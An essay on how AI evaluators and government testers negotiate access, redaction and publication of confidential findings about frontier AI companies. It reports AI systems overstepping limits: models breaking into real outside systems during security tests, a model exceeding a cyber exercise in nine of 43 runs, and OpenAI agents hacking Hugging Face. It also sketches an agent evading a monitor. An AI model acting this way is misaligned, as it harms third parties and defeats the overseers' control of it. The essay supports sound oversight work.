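# When confidential AI oversight bodies should make their findings public

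## Who examines AI companies in private, and what they learn

An AI oversight body is a government tester, independent evaluator or auditor that examines an AI company's models or practices from outside the company. These bodies depend on private access, which is access to unreleased models, internal systems, staff or documents that the public does not have. Most of it is access by consent, which the company may refuse or withdraw, and companies usually set terms on what the body may say afterwards. A finding is a conclusion the body reaches from private access, together with the evidence for it. Some findings matter a good deal to people who can learn of them only if the oversight body discloses them.

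Suppose an evaluator spends three weeks inside a company testing the software that monitors the company's own AI agents for misbehaviour, and works out how an agent could act without being detected. The company's engineers reply that the method depends on artificial test conditions, and they leave the gap open. Publishing the finding might get the gap closed, but it might also give the method to someone who would use it, and the company could decline to invite the evaluator back to examine its next, more capable model. If the evaluator stays quiet, it keeps its access, but everyone else goes on trusting a monitor that an agent could evade.

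The case is invented, but most of its parts are on record. In March 2026 METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates advanced AI agents, reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR acknowledges in the report that its need for good working relations with the companies affected both the design of the exercise and its judgment calls. It sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It is hard to tell from outside whether any evaluator has faced the whole dilemma at once, because one that chose silence would leave no public trace.

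### The bodies and the basis of their access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department. It began work in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It has reported having more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, which makes it large for this field. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier models (the most capable available at a given time), according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

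No British statute obliges a company to open a model to AISI. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and says both companies supplied tools and details of their safeguards that are not public. AISI's results also have no legal force. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI wrote before it changed its name, says one of the institute's purposes is to check companies' claims, but that the science is too young for anyone to certify a system as safe.

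The American counterpart has changed its name more often. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. At the end of September 2026, President Trump made "super intelligence" the executive branch's preferred term for AI. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) connects that change with worry about a public backlash. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

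On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate models before and after release and carry out related research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased leading models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what the model itself can do. Experts from other agencies may take part through a working group, the TRAINS Taskforce. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in 2024, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said that these continue under updated terms, so the centre has agreements with five of the main American developers.

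All of these arrangements are voluntary. According to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's tasks include making voluntary agreements and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. It is also meant to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, which is an awkward task for a tester. The centre has modest means. Congress allowed up to $10 million when it first funded the centre's predecessor in 2024. A bill text of June 2026 from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a centre of this kind by statute. That would prevent a later Commerce Secretary from abolishing it, but would not by itself oblige anyone to submit to testing. The public sees little of the results. The 2026 model assessments that NIST lists among the centre's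 publications name Chinese systems such as DeepSeek V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

The EU AI Office is the only body described here with a legal right of access. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if the documents do not settle whether the company complies, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can do this through a programming interface or by examining the source code, and it may appoint outside experts to do the work. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start of these enforcement powers, so there is little experience of their use. The powers apply to models placed on the European market, and it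 is less certain whether they cover a model that a company uses only internally. The Commission has said the office has more than 125 staff, many of whom work on research funding and industrial policy instead of testing.

Independent evaluators have no legal powers. The best documented is METR, which lists 27 technical staff and six in operations, besides its leadership and policy staff. It is funded mostly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, although it accepts large amounts of free model use from them. It has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU AI Office, which does have legal powers, on risks from loss of control. Apollo Research, a London organisation, specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who use and train them, and it also works by agreement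 with the developers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes those agreements as bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and which let a developer influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Several of the paper's authors work at METR or Apollo Research. They have firsthand knowledge of these contracts, but their field would also grow if companies followed the paper's advice to commission more audits.

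### Embedded assessment

During 2026 Anthropic consented to much deeper access by outsiders. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit a standing team of outside evaluators who would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. This is an embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside a company with access like that of employees. Anthropic says it prefers to show some safety evidence to outsiders who can publish a reasoned conclusion, because making that evidence public would help malicious actors or reveal trade secrets.

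Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few people and too many social ties to AI company staff, and that Anthropic can end whatever authority METR has over it. Gyges is plainly right on the last point. Bank examiners are there by statute and the bank cannot remove them, whereas Anthropic has given METR deep access with no guarantee that it will last. Access under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, also depends on the companies' consent, since they only pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

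METR can still disagree with its host. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of the high-access work, accepts Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But it also concludes that those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold, a finding that a company would not choose to have made public. Anthropic did have a redaction right, meaning that it could remove information from a report before publication under an agreement with METR. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The disagreement in the review was fairly mild, and nobody yet knows how the arrangement would work in a harsher one.

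### Four kinds of finding

Findings differ in who can do something about them, and that largely settles who ought to hear first.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would help a person cause serious harm, or that would let the model cause it unaided. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported that current systems were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. That skill is useful in a hospital laboratory, but it could also help someone make a pathogen. The developer can restrict its own model, but it cannot stop competitors from reaching the same level. The agencies that prepare for biological attacks and cyberattacks therefore need to know about such capabilities early, because their preparations take longer than the time until the next model release. The general finding is useful to the public, but the experimental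 details may be an information hazard, meaning true information that causes harm when published.

Weak safeguards call for almost the opposite order. Safeguards are the filters, refusals and monitors meant to prevent misuse of a model's capabilities. AISI found ways past them in every system it tested, though of two models released six months apart, one took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other. Only the company's engineers can fix such a weakness, and until they do, describing it publicly mainly helps attackers. An oversight body can back a private warning with a remediation deadline, a date set in advance by which the company must fix the problem or the body will publish the finding.

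Some facts about a safeguard are safe to publish straight away. If the cost of breaking each model's safeguards is published, for example, customers can see which product is weaker, but nobody learns how to break it. The research organisation FAR.AI measured what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that an attacker could break Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same tests.

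A bad internal practice is a way of working that creates risk even when all the software does what its designers intended. For example, AI agents inside the leading companies often have permissions similar to those of human staff, yet according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary on METR's risk report, METR knows of no company that strictly requires human oversight of what these agents do. Engineers can't fix this with a patch. Senior management can change the practice but may have chosen it deliberately because close oversight slows the work down, in which case the matter belongs with the board. If the whole industry works this way, the problem is one for government, because a single board has a reason not to slow its own company while its rivals keep their speed.

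A reviewer may also find that a company has made a false or misleading public statement. The people who relied on the statement should be told, and if the company addressed the public, that means the public. Telling management privately helps only if management then issues a correction. In May 2026 METR examined Anthropic's published argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR also issued an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public text along the lines that review anticipated.

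METR had shown that Anthropic's argument fell short, not that its conclusion was false, and most findings about company statements will probably be similar. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies seldom make structured safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Companies also make plain factual errors. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Assembling transcripts to share with METR led the company to discover a fourth in August and correct its statement, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts. The original search had covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also involved internet access.

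A single finding can fall into more than one of these categories. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with the usual safeguards turned off and internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. This is evidence of a dangerous capability and of a readiness to use it without permission. It is also evidence about AISI's test design, and AISI has since stopped enabling internet access as standard in its cyber tests. AISI published an account on 4 August 2026, although it depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access to such models.

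### The ladder of audiences

Escalation means taking a finding to someone with more power to act. The possible audiences can be roughly ordered, and each has a typical weakness that explains why the next is needed.

| Audience | What it can do with a finding | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Reproduce the problem, correct the evaluator's mistakes, repair a safeguard | Cannot change policy or hold back a release |
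| Senior management | Change a practice, delay a release, correct a statement | May have approved the practice or the statement |
| Board | Overrule or replace management | Meets seldom and gets most of its information from management |
| Government body | Warn other agencies, prepare defences, compel changes where the law allows | Often has no power over the company, and may keep the finding to itself |
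| Legislature | Hold hearings, demand testimony, change the law | Slow, partisan and prone to leaks |
| Public | Press every other audience to act, through customers, investors, journalists and voters | Cannot repair anything directly, and includes the attackers |

Public disclosure means telling the public some or all of a finding, from the bare fact that a concern exists to a full report. Unlike every lower step, it can't be taken back. At those lower steps, an oversight body can tell different audiences different amounts. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the complete, unredacted report to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else.

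Some bodies start partway up the ladder. CAISSI is part of a government, so its findings reach officials as soon as its testers record them. METR has to decide whether to approach officials, and its contracts may restrict what it can tell them. People directly harmed by an incident are not on the ladder. They may have no power over the company, but they need to secure their systems and have a claim to be told before the press. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected by the four break-ins.

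### Confidentiality and state secrecy

An oversight body may have to stay quiet because a contract requires it to keep a company's information confidential. The company can waive this duty, in whole or in part, and an evaluator that breaks it faces a lawsuit and loss of access. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality, from public to fully sealed off inside the organisation. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by codename. These restrictions make companies more willing to share information, but they also mean that very few people may be able to debate what to do about an alarming finding.

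State secrecy is imposed by law. A government classifies information because releasing it could damage national security. The company concerned cannot lift the restriction, and an official who breaks it may go to prison. The same information can be both classified and confidential to the company. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 provide for testing in classified settings, although the evaluations CAISI leads itself are unclassified. If testers find a flaw in a model's safeguards in an ordinary laboratory, they can tell the company's engineers the same day. In a classified facility, they may discuss it only with people who hold the right security clearance, and the engineers who could fix it may not have one.

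## Agreeing the right to publish before access begins

An evaluator that works inside a company by consent has no general right to publish what it sees there. The company will usually ask it to sign a confidentiality agreement first, and the evaluator may then disclose only what the agreement allows. If they later disagree over a serious finding, the dispute will mostly be about wording their lawyers settled months earlier, and a court would start from that wording too.

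The evaluator should therefore negotiate the right to publish before access begins. At that point neither side knows what the evaluator will find, and a company that expects a good result gives up little by promising not to cut criticism. Once there is a bad finding, both sides know whom each clause would hurt. The evaluator also has the most leverage at the start, because the company wants to announce a respected outside evaluator, which can still refuse to let the company use its name.

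For its assessment of AI progress at Anthropic, published in November 2026, METR secured the right to disclose any use Anthropic made of its right to redact. Readers therefore know that Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. Without that term, they would have seen a thinner report and might have blamed METR's methods.

### The clauses that settle what an evaluator may say

Some of METR's earlier agreements gave the company final say over the text by requiring METR to submit evaluation reports for approval. The terms of the *Frontier Risk Report* gave the four companies no right to approve the public version, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has editorial control over the report it will write after six weeks inside OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

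An evaluator with editorial control can still take comments from the company, which will often catch real mistakes. Brundage and his co-authors recommend giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors, with safeguards against their influencing the conclusions. METR (2026) did this well in May 2026, when it published the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's risk report side by side, set out the differences in an appendix, and advised readers to use the original. The original records, among other things, that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". A company deserves some credit for improving its case after seeing a draft, but publishing both versions also lets readers see what the case looked like before.

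An evaluator's control over its text is worth much less if the company can remove the evidence. Anthropic's agreement with METR let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and OpenAI's agreement for an investigation in the summer of 2026 gave OpenAI the same right. Almost everything an evaluator learns through private access is non-public, so the evaluator depends on the company's restraint. Apollo Research obtained a narrower clause from OpenAI in November. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to an Apollo statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

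Apollo's clause rules out one motive for removing information, but a company can usually point to another. The design of a weak monitor, for example, is both embarrassing and confidential, and the evaluator would struggle to prove which was the reason for the cut. It would help if the agreement listed the kinds of information the company may remove, such as source code or a working method of attack, and required a reason for each removal. It also matters who settles disputes. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a disagreement about redactions to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These people are more senior than those whose work the report examines, but they are still part of OpenAI.

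Redactions do less damage when readers know about them. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It concedes that this judgment was subjective, and that companies removed a number of interesting supporting details without any note in the text. In the summer investigation at OpenAI, METR (2026) worked with the company to find wording for describing redactions that both could accept. Negotiating the wording gives the company a second chance to soften bad news, because the same missing paragraph could be described as "technical details of the monitor" or as "figures on how often the monitor failed".

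Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the word "meta-transparency" for the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of an evaluator's work, and calls OpenAI's agreement to it an essential part of the project. This right is probably the easiest protection to obtain, because it helps readers judge how far to trust the findings that are published without requiring the company to reveal its secrets.

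Companies also need time to read a draft. METR sent the four participants in its spring exercise a draft one week before the planned publication date, to notify them, not to ask for approval, and then made minor edits for accuracy. A week is enough to correct a wrong number. If the review period has no end date, a company can postpone a report indefinitely without ever refusing publication, so the agreement should let the evaluator publish if the company has not replied by a set date. Delay is harmful in this field. METR's review of the models Anthropic had on 15 July came out on 5 November, about sixteen weeks later.

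A company may be able to stop publication altogether by withdrawing. METR let participants in the spring exercise withdraw silently at any point before they had approved the use of their non-public information. The report covers the four companies that stayed to the end, and readers cannot tell whether another dropped out. If companies leave when the results look bad, the published results will make the industry look better than it is. An evaluator could insist on the right to announce a withdrawal, although some companies might then decline to take part. METR allowed silent withdrawal partly to protect its relationships with the companies. That was defensible for a first attempt, but silent withdrawal would be a poor permanent rule.

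The last clause concerns whistleblowing. American federal law gives some protection whatever the contract says. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an individual, including a contractor, may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This provision does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper, and it helps little when the conduct is dangerous but legal, as much risky AI development is. An agreement can cover such conduct by stating that nothing in it prevents the evaluator's staff from reporting a serious danger to a named public authority. Transluce's published terms contain no such statement, and the escalation route they describe ends at the board committee.

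### Four levels of disclosure

All these clauses serve a larger choice about how much the public should get. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, set out four options:

1. no information about the review;
2. a statement that the review occurred;
3. a summary report;
4. a detailed report.

The second option may be worse than the first. If a company announces that a review is complete and publishes nothing else, it gains credibility because many people will assume that the reviewer was satisfied. A summary report gives the reviewer's verdict, but outsiders can't check it.

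Charnock and his colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. Each would explain what the evaluators examined, what they found and on what evidence, how uncertain they were, and which of their recommendations the company had not yet addressed. The company would see the report first and have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control, so the company could not remove findings because they were unfavourable, and would tell readers whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. The company would then publish a response, with a plan for the recommendations it meant to adopt.

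A fixed timetable, with a report every three months whatever the findings, is also easier for the company to tolerate. If an evaluator published only when it was worried, every report would look like an accusation and the company would have a reason to fight it. But three months is a long time to wait when something has gone badly wrong, so the paper also recommends targeted investigations after serious incidents.

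The case for the fourth level over the third depends on the science being unsettled. Cotra argues that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to read the evidence and reach their own view on hard scientific questions rather than rely on the evaluators' judgment. Published evidence also lets people evaluate the evaluators. If evaluators release only their verdicts, a company can hire a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing.

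Cotra gives another reason to publish detailed reports, which is that they spread good practice through the industry. Companies find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information with competitors in private, so they learn about one another's safety work mainly from what is public. But detailed reports can also reveal how to build more capable models faster, which Anthropic cites as its reason for redacting. Sharing good practice conflicts with protecting that information only where the evidence about risk also shows how to make progress. The overlap is often small for monitoring and security controls, but nearly complete for the speed of AI research.

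Amodei's September 2026 terms for outside evaluators give Anthropic a redaction right that is narrower than an open-ended one but broader than the one Charnock and his colleagues want. Like Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, the terms do not allow the company to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it could still redact for commercial reasons. When Anthropic described its approach in October, it gave compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. It also said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, so from the start redaction seemed much more likely to affect METR's evidence than its conclusions.

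### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of research speed at Anthropic is the best test so far of what such terms allow. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but it still gave METR more access than METR expected (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

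Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Outsiders can examine the part of the evidence that comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's older scores had been too low or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

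METR also judged that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October, perhaps 80% of it, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. These conclusions have the most serious implications, since an AI system that speeds up the building of its successor could leave everyone less time to react. They are also hard to check from benchmark scores alone.

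Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It told METR that this information was confidential and could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

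This defence deserves some weight. If the worry is that AI research is moving too fast, it would make little sense for an evaluator to publish details that could speed it up. But keeping such details from competitors also helps the company commercially, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive influenced a given cut. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

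The loss is greater because the redacted evidence was ambiguous. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. If the evidence had clearly supported one conclusion, a trustworthy witness's account would have been nearly enough. Since it didn't, more readers would have helped, but the redactions kept them from seeing it.

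The cuts also affected which evidence reached the public. In informal polls on the company's internal messaging system, staff said that the most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, yet it stayed in the public version while stronger material was cut. Commentators have had to guess what was removed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that it has a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to publish, and he suggests that Congress should obtain the full report. AP (2026) told a general audience that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is roughly the form in which most people will have heard the conclusion.

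Even so, METR was able to publish much that Anthropic might have preferred to keep private. It stated its main conclusions freely and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It disclosed that it had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, and that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. It also disclosed that a member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

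The most pointed disclosure concerned the wording of Anthropic's public August risk report, which described the speed-up from AI as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, the company gave a central estimate slightly under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was defensible, but it sounded firmer than the private reasoning behind it. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out, and the redaction terms did not prevent it.

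In another case, METR could report how hidden evidence affected its conclusions without revealing that evidence. On 20 October 2026 it published a review of another section of the same risk report, on misalignment, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. But examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

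A reader of that review learns whether the hidden examples make the monitoring look better or worse, though not what the examples are. This may be the most useful thing an evaluator can say when the company has a broad right to redact. Readers who are told only that important evidence is missing know to be less certain, but not which way to adjust their view. The evaluator should ask for permission to state the direction explicitly, because a company could argue that the direction is non-public information.

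### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI had a redaction right as broad as Anthropic's but used it differently. In July 2026, its internal agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, over several days. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. OpenAI agreed at the outset that they could outline the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. Yet METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

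Cotra, who was one of the three, thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. Charnock and his colleagues describe other weaknesses in the investigation. The team could not query the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly, and it had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Two companies therefore had nearly the same right on paper, but readers got most of the important evidence in one case and less than half in the other. The difference probably has more to do with the subject matter than with the companies' characters. The hack was already public, and an account of how agents misbehaved is of little use to a competitor, while Anthropic's research metrics would be valuable to one. A broad clause sets the worst case but doesn't predict how a company will use it. An evaluator should negotiate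 with the worst case in mind because it can't know beforehand which kind of finding it will make.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and timing publication. The assessors' tasks and terms differ a good deal.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
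|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports; limits on using what employees say |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish findings as the work proceeds |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date; a second study, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement | Sets its own priorities within the run and the access agreed |
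| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models; full findings go to the board committee |

Transluce has accepted the most consequential restriction, which is that it may publish results only about released models, even though it will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If that internal model deceived its testers, Transluce could tell the Safety and Security Committee but not the public. Embedded assessment has most to offer on internal models, because outsiders can study a released model without working inside the company. Transluce has at least announced the restriction in advance, so nobody should read its silence about internal models as reassurance.

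Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Some caution is reasonable, since an engineer talking informally may be wrong, and staff may speak more openly if they know that a stray remark won't appear in a report. But such conversations are often how an outsider learns that a rule isn't followed in practice. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

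In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce must ask OpenAI for anything further, though it will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. By 4 December Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), which adds that the limits may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. A right to publish findings does not help an evaluator that cannot reach any, but Apollo was able to complain before its assessment was over because it also had the right to describe its access.

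### What the law forbids and requires

Statutes can replace some of this bargaining, but existing ones do more to inform governments than the public. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. It would bind officials who evaluate a model under Article 92 and any outside experts they appoint. Under the same article, these duties do not affect the authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings. The EU AI Office could therefore warn people about a dangerous model without publishing everything behind the warning. It is unclear how specific such a warning could be, because there is so little enforcement experience.

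California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, apparently including evaluators, though a confidentiality agreement might prevent them from doing so. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The statute's definition of an incident mostly covers harm that has occurred or a developer's loss of control, so an evaluator's finding that a safeguard is weak would often fall outside it.

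SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only those employees of a developer whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An embedded evaluator may do much the same work but would probably not qualify, because they work for another organisation. The statute's rule on redaction is more helpful. A developer that removes information from a safety document it has to publish must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, and must keep the original for five years. Evaluators could ask for the same terms in their contracts. Keeping the original matters because someone with legal powers may want to see it later.

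Illinois goes further on access. Its SB 315, in the passages that Charnock and his colleagues quote, requires large frontier developers to retain a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance. But the company still hires the auditor, and the audit covers compliance with the statute's requirements, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A company could meet all of them while running a model that alarmed outside testers. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act also asks its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, though companies choose whether to sign.

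A company required to commission an audit can still replace a critical auditor with a more lenient one. Brundage and his co-authors propose standardised terms of engagement to prevent this. If every auditor demanded the same publication rights, a company could not get better terms by changing auditors. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for operating conditions, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. For now, the standard mainly makes differences between agreements visible.

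### Whether an invited evaluator can check its host

Some critics think that better clauses do not address the main problem. They argue that a company that can refuse the next visit has leverage over the evaluator that no contract removes, and that the evaluator will censor itself long before anyone invokes a right to redact. A reader's comment under the online summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* argues that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Gyges' complaint that Anthropic can end METR's authority at will is a version of the same argument. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the November pilots unacceptable, although he welcomes the work as a voluntary step by OpenAI.

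METR has supplied some of the best evidence for the critics. In the spring exercise it had the right to publish without approval, but it set a relatively high bar for resisting redactions and avoided inviting prominent comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. In November it noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

It replies that it stands by its claims and conclusions despite these pressures. It describes the spring exercise as a step towards a model that others can copy, with more access and editorial independence than earlier evaluations offered, but says the exercise was not designed to provide robust accountability. It wants future assessments, by itself or others, to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

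The reply is candid, and METR's conduct since then partly supports it. Its October review called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", which a reviewer under the company's control would be unlikely to write. The companies have little financial hold over METR, since it refuses their funding and raised commitments of around $71 million from other sources in six months of 2026. But it does depend on them for access, and the critics are right that it has no substitute for that.

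METR's reviews of Anthropic in May, October and November all criticised the company's evidence or reasoning, but all agreed that the current risk was low. If METR had concluded that the risk was high, Anthropic would have had much more reason to use every right in the contract and to reconsider the invitation, and METR would have known this while drafting. Good terms can't remove that pressure, but they can limit what the company gains by applying it. If the evaluator is allowed to announce a refusal of access, a withdrawal of access or a material redaction, the company can't keep the evaluator silent simply by denying access.

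## Warning the company first and setting a deadline

Even an evaluator with a firm right to publish should usually tell the company first. Its engineers can then start on a repair right away without attackers learning of the problem. Staff are also more likely to show the evaluator the next problem if the last one was not publicized without warning. The economist Edward Simpson Prescott similarly argues that banks are likely to be less candid with examiners who disclose what they learn.

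This approach clearly worked for one bug found during METR's three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's internal monitoring. The bug left some of the agents' activity unmonitored, and METR says it was fixed less than 24 hours after its researcher discovered it. METR gave Anthropic the full 26-page report and showed some METR staff only a redacted version. It published more detailed findings in May, about two months after announcing the exercise.

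An outside tip led to an even quicker response in April 2026. A few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access had stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it.

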